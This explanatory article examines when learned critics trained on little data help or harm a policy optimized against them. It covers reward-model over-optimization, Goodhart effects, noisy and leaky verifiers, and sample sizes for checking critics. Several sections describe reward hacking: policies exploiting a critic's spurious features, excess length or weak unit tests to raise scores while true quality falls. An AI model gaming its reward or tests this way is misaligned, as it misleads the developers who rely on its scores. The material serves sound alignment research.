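# When learned critics have too little data to give a useful training signal

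## What is a learned critic, and what counts as harm?

A learned critic is a machine-learning model that scores another model's outputs, using a rule learned from examples rather than a formula written by hand. Developers use critics for qualities that are hard to define with a formula, such as how good a summary is. People can still read two summaries and say which they prefer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 such choices, trained a critic to predict them, and then adjusted a language model so that its summaries of Reddit posts scored higher. Readers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries.

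Judgments like these are expensive and slow to collect, so many critics are trained on far fewer. The score can then diverge from the quality it is meant to measure, and a model optimized for the score may end up no better than before, or worse. Anyone who builds a critic therefore needs to know how many examples it needs before optimizing against it improves the model, and when further optimization starts to do harm.

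### The policy and its critics

The *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model that developers train or steer. It takes an input $x$, such as a question, and produces an output $y$, such as an answer, with probability $\pi(y|x)$. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the policy before any optimization against the critic. For a language model, this is usually a version already trained to imitate good answers.

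Critics come in four main kinds, which differ in their training data.

| Critic | Training data | What its score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Comparisons: two outputs for the same input, and which one a judge preferred | How good an output is, relative to others |
| Verifier | Graded solutions, each correct or incorrect | The probability that a solution is correct |
| Discriminator | Real examples or expert behavior, alongside the policy's own outputs | The probability that an output is real |
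| Value network | Returns: partial outputs, and the reward the policy went on to receive | The reward the policy will finally get |

These categories overlap in practice. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that some researchers train on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, so the critic is trained like a reward model but serves as a verifier. Other verifiers grade each step of a solution and need a label for every step.

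These critics differ in how easily they can get training data. A verifier's labels are easy to produce wherever a program can check the final answer. Half of a discriminator's examples are outputs from the policy, which can generate as many as needed, but the other half are real examples, which are scarce. A value network's targets come from the policy's own attempts and go out of date whenever the policy changes.

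Reward models need one more piece of machinery, since a comparison says which output is better without saying how good either is. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every output a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

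Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the critic to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the logistic loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons. A critic that scores everything alike has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every pair. If it puts the preferred output ahead by 2, the loss falls to 0.13; if it puts the wrong one ahead by 2, the loss is 2.13. The figure of 0.69 is worth remembering, because a reward model whose loss on fresh comparisons stays there has learned nothing of use.

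Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, makes this point. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

### Two ways to optimize against a critic

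The simpler way is *best-of-N*, which means drawing N outputs from the reference policy, scoring them all, and keeping the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. All the optimization comes from the selection, and a larger N means more optimization.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy produces a batch of outputs, the critic scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This often repeats over thousands of batches. Many such algorithms also train a value network to forecast the score. The forecast serves as a baseline, and an output counts as good if it scores higher than that.

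To say how far either method has taken the policy from its starting point, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence of a new policy from a reference policy is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the new policy and under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. If the new policy produced only the top-scoring 1% of the reference policy's outputs, in unchanged proportions, each would be 100 times as likely as before, and the divergence would be $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

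For best-of-N there is a handy formula:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

If all possible outputs are ranked by score, each has a quantile $u$, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary draw from the reference policy has a uniform quantile, and the highest of N draws has density $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence of the highest draw's distribution from the reference policy is the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ under that density, which is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. This is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.83 nats, for N = 16 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000, so about sixty times the computation gives only about three times the divergence.

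*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Its counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-N can always return the better one, which puts it $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the starting policy, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when each output is so rare that the N draws rarely repeat, a condition that fits long texts fairly well but not one-word answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to a wider class of models, including ones with continuous outputs.

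KL divergence is also a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimization. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without affecting quality.

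Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it was, so with N = 16, a one-in-a-million blunder becomes at most a 16-in-a-million blunder. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so developers usually subtract a penalty from the score in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues used theirs to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep outputs close to those in the critic's training data.

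### Gain, no effect, over-optimization, loss

The *true reward* is the quality one actually wants, and the critic only estimates it. The yardstick for everything that follows is the change in average true reward relative to the reference policy:

$$\Delta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{true}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_{\text{true}}].$$

The definition of harm does not include the critic's own score. Optimization raises that score almost by construction, so an increase is not evidence of a gain.

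Measuring true reward with human judges at every stage is expensive, so Gao and colleagues use a large reward model instead. This *gold reward model* labels the comparisons used to train a smaller critic, and later grades the optimized policy. They acknowledge that human labels can differ from what people really want, a source of error this setup leaves out. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not remove that error.

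Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reference policy solves 40 of 100 problems in a single attempt. When a verifier picks the best of N attempts, the policy solves 46 at N = 4, 43 at N = 64 and 37 at N = 1,000, while the verifier's average score rises throughout. At N = 4 the policy has gained six points. At N = 64 it is *over-optimized*, meaning that the score still rises while the true reward falls, but it remains three points ahead of the reference policy. The *break-even point*, where the whole gain has gone, is somewhere between N = 64 and N = 1,000, and at N = 1,000 the policy is three points behind. If the verifier's scores had no connection with correctness, the policy would solve about 40 problems at every N. That would count as no effect, even though the KL divergence would grow exactly as before.

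Over-optimization and loss are easy to confuse, partly because the literature uses "reward hacking" for both. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the "hacking threshold" as the peak of the true reward, so a policy can be well past the threshold and still much better than the reference policy. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) reports results for best-of-N with N from 2 to 48, using an 8-billion-parameter language model and a reward model of the same size, on a benchmark of exam questions. Accuracy first rose and then fell, while the critic's score kept rising. This establishes over-optimization, but establishing a loss would require comparing the accuracy at large N with that of a single unselected draw.

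Khalaf and colleagues proved that for best-of-N and some related methods, under mild conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization grows. It can therefore follow four patterns: steady gain, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, or steady decline. They call their theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which seems too strong, since it allows steady gain. The theorem does rule out a curve that keeps changing direction, which makes the best stopping point much easier to look for. If the true reward only declines, it peaks at the reference policy, and the right amount of optimization is none. If it falls and then rises, anyone who cautiously tests the critic at small N would reject it even though it helps at larger N.

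### What scarce data do to a critic

A critic with too few examples can fail in several ways, and they lead to different outcomes on the yardstick.

A critic trained on too little data may learn nothing, in which case its scores on new outputs are unrelated to quality. Best-of-N then does no better or worse than picking an output at random, and only wastes compute. Reinforcement learning is probably more harmful, because the weights keep moving toward outputs with arbitrarily high scores, and most changes to a competent policy make it worse.

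Reward models are the learned critics most exposed to a shortage of data. Each comparison they train on carries at most one bit of information, and usually less because judges disagree. In the summarization work, the hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If we treat the researchers' choices as correct, a comparison at 77% agreement carries about a fifth of a bit. Verifiers and discriminators also train on single-bit labels, but these are often clean, because a program can check an answer and there is no doubt about which images came from a camera. Even with noise-free labels, Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

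A critic fails in a different way when it memorizes its training examples. It judges those examples correctly but does little better than chance on anything else, so its high training accuracy is no guide to how useful it is. The risk is greatest for discriminators, which train repeatedly on the same limited set of real examples. A discriminator that has memorized them can reject everything else, including a perfect imitation, and so give the policy no direction in which to improve. Developers of reward models usually avoid the problem by going through the data only once. They seem to lose little by doing so. When Gao and colleagues made four passes over the same comparisons instead of one, the true reward after optimization did not change, whereas four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The risk for verifiers is intermediate. Their datasets can be large but contain many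 solutions to only a handful of problems, and a verifier can do well on such a dataset by memorizing the handful of answers.

The hardest failure to notice is a critic that is accurate only near its training examples. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the critic learns to reward length. It passes any test on held-out examples from the same source, because longer answers are better there too. Optimization then pushes the policy toward answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps but the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart, after the adage that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. They expect it to be the main reason true reward in their experiments fell instead of leveling off. Training against such a critic produces a real gain at first, then over-optimization,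 and eventually goes past the break-even point if nobody stops it.

A lack of data is the greatest risk for reward models and verifiers, because their training normally ends before the policy is optimized against them. Discriminators and value networks usually keep getting new outputs from the policy as it changes. But whenever the policy starts producing something new, a value network has few returns from which to predict the outcome.

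Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on others from the same task, from over-optimization, where the policy does improve on the metric but the metric "was never quite right". This distinction holds for the policy but is less sharp for a critic with little data, since the critic's overfitting may be what makes the metric wrong. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law for much the same reason. In practice, the remedies differ. More examples of the same kind help a critic that has learned nothing or has memorized its data, but a critic that is right only near its examples needs examples of the outputs the policy is moving toward.

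## How good must a critic be before optimizing against it helps?

Even a poor critic can improve a policy. For a small amount of optimization, it only has to score better outputs slightly higher on average. With a small dataset, it is hard to train a critic that still does this once the policy starts to change.

### The covariance condition

For one fixed input, write $s(y)$ for the critic's score of an output $y$. A simple model of optimization *tilts* the reference policy toward high scores:

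$$\pi_b(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{b\, s(y)}}{Z(b)}.$$

The number $b \ge 0$ is the strength of optimization, and $Z(b)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At $b = 0$ the policy is unchanged, and as $b$ grows, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs. The tilted policy maximizes the average score minus $1/b$ times the KL divergence, so it is the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce if training worked perfectly.

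As $b$ increases, each output's probability grows or shrinks at a relative rate of $s(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[s]$, which is how far its score lies above the policy's current average. The average true reward therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{db}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r_{\text{true}}] = \sum_y r_{\text{true}}(y)\,\pi_b(y)\,\big(s(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[s]\big) = \text{Cov}_{\pi_b}(r_{\text{true}}, s).$$

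The first step helps if true reward and score have a positive covariance under the reference policy. Further steps help as long as the covariance under the *current* policy stays positive, and the true reward peaks when that covariance reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues derive the same condition for a soft version of best-of-N, which picks among the N draws at random but favors those with higher scores. Replacing the true reward with $s$ in the formula gives the variance of the scores, which is never negative, so the critic's own score keeps rising whatever happens to quality.

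*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of a critic that passes the test at the start and fails it later. A policy has three possible outputs. The critic's score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that output C has a lot of.

| Output | Reference probability | True acceptability | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
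| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The covariance under the reference policy is +0.0097, so optimization starts by helping. It moves probability from B to A, and only later from A to C:

| Strength $b$ | Mean acceptability | Mean score | Probability of C | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.743 | 0.552 | 2% | 0 |
| 28.6 (peak) | 0.862 | 0.619 | 7% | 0.60 |
| 120.9 (break-even) | 0.743 | 0.626 | 31% | 1.10 |
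| No limit | 0.400 | 0.640 | 100% | 3.91 |

Best-of-N follows the same pattern. Its mean acceptability peaks at 0.844 at N = 4 and falls below the reference policy's at N = 19.

This critic would look good in an ordinary evaluation. If we draw pairs of different outputs from the reference policy, it ranks 92% of them correctly. All its mistakes involve C, and about one in eight test sets of 100 outputs would contain no C. Accuracy on the reference policy's outputs reflects the slope at $b = 0$ but is little help in predicting where the curve turns. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same pattern in a traffic simulation, where the optimized policy stops cars indefinitely on on-ramps. Human drivers almost never do this, so we can't predict the failure from the correlation between score and true reward in human driving.

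The covariance can also change sign more than once. The theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that the true reward changes direction at most once is therefore too broad as stated. Suppose there are four kinds of output with true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, in order of increasing score, and each is far rarer than the one before. As N grows, best-of-N returns mostly the second kind, then the third, then the fourth, so the true reward rises, falls and rises again. It is safe to assume at most one turning point only if the average true reward at each score changes direction at most once as the score increases.

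### When a bad critic is harmless

Best-of-N does no harm with a critic that has learned nothing, as long as each draw gets a fresh random score. The choice is then a lottery between draws from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}(y_{\text{chosen}})] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{draw } i \text{ wins})\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_{\text{true}}] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_{\text{true}}].$$

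A trained critic differs from this lottery in one respect: it gives the same output the same score every time. The difference matters for short answers but hardly matters for long texts, which rarely repeat. Suppose a policy gets a yes-or-no question right 90% of the time. At large N both answers turn up among the draws, and a critic with random scores rates the wrong one higher half the time, so accuracy falls to 50% on average. Strong tilting has the same effect. In both cases, random scores favor rare outputs, and a competent policy's rare outputs are usually worse than its common ones.

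A critic can avoid this loss by scoring each output at its posterior mean, which is its expected true reward given the training data $D$:

$$s(y) = \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}(y) \mid D].$$

Optimizing against such a critic cannot lower the expected true reward. Among any N outputs the policy draws, the one with the highest score has, by definition, at least as high an expected true reward as one picked at random. Tilting the policy toward higher scores never lowers its mean score, which equals its expected true reward. With no data and no reason to favor either answer, this critic would score yes and no the same, so best-of-N would again pick draws at random and get 90% right. Gans proves a related result for a critic whose score is the probability that an output is acceptable, given the available information. Tilting toward that score never lowers the average of any payoff that increases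 with the probability.

The guarantee holds only on average over the possibilities the data leave open, and only if the critic's prior assumptions are right. Optimizing against one particular critic can still lower true reward. Most trained critics aren't posterior means, but a weaker property is enough. Let $m(s)$ be the average true reward of the reference policy's outputs that have score $s$. Tilting reweights outputs by score alone, so it leaves $m(s)$ unchanged and shifts probability toward higher $s$. If $m(s)$ never falls as $s$ rises, no amount of tilting can lower the average true reward, however noisy the critic is. The same is true of best-of-N when outputs don't repeat.

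Optimizing against a critic can therefore do harm only if, over some range of scores, higher-scoring outputs are worse on average. Systematic errors, like the spurious feature in Gans's example, can cause this, and so can overconfidence. A critic with little data on some kind of output may give it scores that are right on average but scattered far too widely. If that kind of output is bad, the examples that were scored too high by chance will fill the top of the ranking. A posterior mean would pull such scores toward the average, and would pull them further the less the data support them.

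### Signal, noise and heavy tails

With normal distributions we can work out exactly what noise costs. Let the score be the true reward plus an independent error with mean zero, and let the two have variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. If $\mu$ is the reference policy's average true reward, then

$$m(s) = \mu + \rho\,(s - \mu), \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

This is a straight line that slopes upward for any finite amount of noise, so optimization always helps. The gain at a given KL divergence is

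$$\Delta = \sqrt{\rho}\;\sigma_r\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}.$$

At 2 nats, a perfect critic would raise the true reward by 2 standard deviations. If the critic's error has the same variance as the true reward, the gain is 1.4 standard deviations, and if it has nine times the variance, the gain is 0.63. In the noisiest case, the critic's score rises ten times as much as the true reward, so it greatly overstates the gain, but the true reward still improves.

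Normal errors are rarely extreme, though. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They proved that if such an error is independent of the true reward, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, then selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true reward back to where it started. The critic ends up useless but not harmful, because an enormous score nearly always comes from an enormous error and carries almost no information about quality. By contrast, they proved that if the errors are independent with light enough tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, the same selection makes the true reward grow without limit.

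A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem in the heavy-tailed case. Suppose the chance that a reference output scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. If the policy shifts a thousandth of its probability to outputs that score above 10,000, the average score rises by more than 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, without any real improvement.

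Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model, and most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. A direct search for high-scoring strings also found no way to raise the average score much with a small change to the policy. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from where it started, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

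Independent, light-tailed errors should not make the true reward fall, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, and that outputs with large positive errors tend to have features people dislike. They also allow that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails. But heavy tails alone only bring the true reward back to its starting level, so if it falls below that level, the errors must depend on quality.

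The error can depend on true reward even when its average does not. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true reward but is large only for mediocre outputs. Those outputs then get all the highest scores, so strong optimization produces nothing better. If the error were large only for the worst outputs, strong optimization would select those instead and lower the true reward.

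### Pass/fail critics

A verifier that only passes or fails solutions has a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of correct solutions it passes, and a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of incorrect ones it passes. For a policy with accuracy $a$, the covariance between correctness and verdict is

$$\text{Cov} = a(1-a)\,J, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

Accuracy affects the size of the covariance but not its sign. The direction of learning depends only on whether $J$, known as Youden's index, is positive. A verifier that passes 50% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones has $J = 0.1$, which is enough.

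Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached the same condition for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In GRPO the policy attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm measures each attempt's reward against the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. In the simplest version of their model, with one correct and one incorrect answer, accuracy changes at the rate

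$$\dot{a} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,a^2(1-a)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. If $J$ is positive, accuracy climbs toward 100%; if it is negative, accuracy falls toward zero. Noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate, hence the title. The formula also implies that a problem the policy never solves stays unsolved, since the rate is zero at $a = 0$.

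To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 10,239 Python problems, flipping a fixed share of the verdicts at random. They used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The model initially solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
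| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction of change every time, and a verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so it is still unclear whether noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged. The formula can explain why the two rows with $J = 0.3$ differ. At an accuracy of 12.8%, a verifier that rejects every wrong answer but also most correct ones produces verdicts with a small $\sigma$, so the formula predicts learning more than twice as fast as with a verifier that passes 70% of wrong answers.

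*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) ran similar tests with an 8-billion-parameter model on basic Python problems, 374 for training and 90 for validation. The score is roughly the share of unit tests that the model's programs pass. In the main experiment, every test result for a whole group of attempts was reversed with probability $p$. A reversal flips the sign of the group's learning signal, so the average signal is $1 - 2p$ times its clean value, and this factor is again $J$. The untrained model scored 0.487, and training with clean rewards raised its score to a peak of 0.900. The peak was 0.896 with 20% noise, 0.880 with 30%, 0.817 with 40% and 0.599 with 50%.

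They also tried 25 combinations of error rates, setting the false-negative and false-positive rates independently to 5%, 15%, 30%, 40% or 50%. Peak scores ranged from 0.781 to 0.906, and fell below 0.86 only when both rates were at least 40%. Even with both rates at 50%, where $J$ is zero, the trained model ended far above the untrained one. This result doesn't refute the theory, because answers without a properly marked code block received a penalty that the noise didn't affect, and the model could learn from that alone. The grid also can't show which type of error is worse, because each combination had a single run and the noise was applied to whole groups at once. When only one type of error occurred, whichever it was, all the attempts in a group got the same reward and the model learned nothing from comparing them.

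A critic's usefulness depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as its error rate. With 10% noise, reversing whole groups gave a peak of 0.891, compared with 0.864 for reversing single attempts and 0.854 for reversing single test results, though some of these settings had only two runs. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. This looks like over-optimization, though still well short of break-even. Both judges passed more than 90% of the correct results, but a pass from the smaller judge was less reliable.

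### Errors that repeat

Random flips average out over training because the same wrong program fails on most attempts. A real test suite that misses a bug misses it every time. If the verdict on each output is fixed, strong tilting leaves the reference policy restricted to outputs that pass, and its accuracy becomes

$$\frac{a\,\text{TPR}}{a\,\text{TPR} + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

This is higher than $a$ whenever $J$ is positive, but it stays below 100% as long as any wrong output passes. For example, a policy that starts at 40% accuracy would level off at 67% with a verifier whose TPR is 90% and FPR is 30%. Repeated errors therefore do affect the outcome of training. An algorithm that concentrates on a single passing answer can do worse, since that answer may be wrong.

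In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a preregistered experiment to measure how much weak tests harm training. Two groups of 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same 250 Python tasks for 400 steps, with five runs each. One group's reward came from the benchmark's original tests, about three per task. The other's came from a separate set of about 105 tests per task, which caught many wrong programs that the original tests missed. On 292 held-out tasks, the group with the stricter tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. That bound is within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance, but it isn't negligible next to total improvements of only 1.6 to 2.9 points.

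The leaky tests rewarded a lot of bad code. On tasks where they were known to leak, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The stricter tests also rejected some correct programs, so Zhang audited all 2,821 disputed programs and found that about 48% were incorrect. But the share of rewards going to incorrect programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The leak seems to have left existing errors in place without teaching the model new ones, though longer training or a more capable model might change that.

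More systematic errors can do much more damage. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026) in which consistent false positives led to anything from a lower plateau to complete collapse, depending more on the pattern of errors than on their overall rate. However, Zhang also cites Shao and colleagues (2025), who reported that completely random rewards can produce large gains on a math benchmark because of a bias in how GRPO limits the size of its updates. An improvement after training therefore doesn't prove that the critic was informative.

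### Why an accurate critic can still teach slowly

Reward-model benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the better output gets the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the covariance also depends on how far apart they are. If a policy is right half the time, a critic that gives every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50 has perfect accuracy, but its covariance with correctness is 0.0025. A pass/fail verifier that fails 20% of correct answers and passes 20% of wrong ones has a covariance of 0.15, so at the same strength $b$, the first optimization step against the verifier improves the policy sixty times as fast.

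Policy-gradient training repeatedly adjusts a policy's weights in whatever direction raises the average score fastest. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the critic's scores vary little across the policy's own outputs, this training raises both the score and the true reward slowly. A more accurate critic can therefore be less effective for training than a less accurate one. The best critic also depends on the policy, because the same critic can give widely varying scores to one policy's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's.

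When a critic has little data, low variance in its scores is partly helpful. If the scores are posterior means, they hardly vary across answers, so the policy stays close to the reference until the data justify moving it. Increasing $b$, or dividing by the standard deviation of the scores as GRPO does, makes the policy move faster again but also amplifies errors in the scores. Neither the low variance nor the rescaling affects best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. The critic that scores correct answers 0.51 and incorrect ones 0.50 would pick a correct answer whenever one was among the draws.

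## How many examples does a classifier need to tell two distributions apart?

A critic that does no better than chance on new outputs can't improve a policy, so a developer with few examples must first check whether the critic has learned anything. For a discriminator, this is a standard problem in statistics. Real examples come from one probability distribution and the policy's outputs from another, and a *two-sample test* uses a sample from each to decide whether the distributions differ. A discriminator can serve as the test, and the sample-size calculation for that test also gives the number of examples needed to check any critic whose judgments are either right or wrong.

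### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure in five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of examples from the two distributions and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
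5. Work out how often a fair coin would do at least as well. If the answer is below a threshold chosen in advance, conclude that the distributions differ.

If the two distributions are identical, an example carries no information about its label, and every prediction is right with probability one half. The number of correct predictions on $n$ test examples then has the same distribution as the number of heads in $n$ fair coin tosses, whatever classifier we use. For large $n$, the measured accuracy is roughly normal with mean $1/2$ and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. This holds only for held-out examples, since a classifier can memorize its training examples.

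The threshold in the last step is the *significance level* $\alpha$, the probability of announcing a difference when there is none. The *power* is the probability of announcing a difference when there is one. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of new examples, is $1/2 + \epsilon$. Theorem 1 of Lopez-Paz and Oquab gives the approximate power as

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - z_{1-\alpha}/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right),$$

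where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the point below which a fraction $1-\alpha$ of that distribution lies. The test announces a difference when the measured accuracy exceeds $1/2 + z_{1-\alpha}/(2\sqrt{n})$, and the formula is the chance that a normal variable with mean $1/2+\epsilon$ and variance $(1/4-\epsilon^2)/n$ clears that bar. Solving for $n$ at 5% significance and 80% power gives these sample sizes:

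| True accuracy | Test examples needed | Measured accuracy needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15,450 | 50.7% |
| 52% | 3,860 | 51.3% |
| 55% | 620 | 53.3% |
| 60% | 150 | 56.7% |
| 70% | 36 | 63.6% |

Halving the classifier's lead over chance quadruples the number of test examples needed. Large differences take few examples to detect. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units to distinguish machine-learning papers from different subject areas. It found the difference in every trial for all five pairs of areas, with between 138 and 394 test examples. A competent policy's outputs differ less obviously from real examples, so a discriminator needs more test examples, as in the rows nearer the top of the table.

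### Checking a reward model

The same arithmetic applies to a reward model. One that has learned nothing will score the preferred output higher in about half of held-out comparisons. If a reward model's true accuracy is 55%, it takes about 620 held-out comparisons to show, with 80% power, that it beats chance.

Disagreement among judges increases the number of comparisons needed. If a judge picks the better output with probability $q$, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the critic's, the critic's measured lead over chance is $2q-1$ times its real lead. At the 77% agreement rate that Stiennon and colleagues reported for their labelers, this factor is 0.54. A critic that picks the better output 60% of the time then appears to be 55.4% accurate, and it takes about 530 comparisons instead of 150 to distinguish it from chance.

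The formula is also valid only if the test examples are independent and nobody used them to choose the critic. Ten comparisons of answers to the same question provide less evidence than ten comparisons on different questions. And if a developer tests ten useless critics with unrelated errors, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass at the 5% level. Lopez-Paz and Oquab allow any amount of model selection that uses only the training split.

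### Dividing scarce examples

The classifier can't learn from the examples held out for testing, so a larger test set increases $n$ but leaves fewer training examples, which lowers $\epsilon$. The test's power depends mainly on $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$.

*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for linear classifiers separating two high-dimensional normal distributions with slightly different means, the test has the most power when half the examples are used for training and half for testing. When data are scarce, the classifier's lead over chance, $\epsilon$, grows roughly as $\sqrt{n_{\text{train}}}$. The test's power depends on $\epsilon\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}}$, which is then roughly proportional to $\sqrt{n_{\text{train}}\, n_{\text{test}}}$. For a fixed total number of examples, this is largest when $n_{\text{train}}$ and $n_{\text{test}}$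 are equal. In simulations with 200 dimensions and 200 examples from each distribution, an even split had a power of 0.715, compared with 0.437 when 10% of the examples were used for training and 0.301 when 90% were.

An even split is best for detecting a difference, but it leaves only half the data for training, and someone building a critic mostly wants a good one. It seems more sensible to decide what accuracy would make the critic worth using, hold out the number of test examples the table gives for that accuracy, and train on the rest. With 1,000 comparisons, holding out 200 is enough to show that a critic with a true accuracy of about 59% beats chance, but a critic at 55% would usually fail this test.

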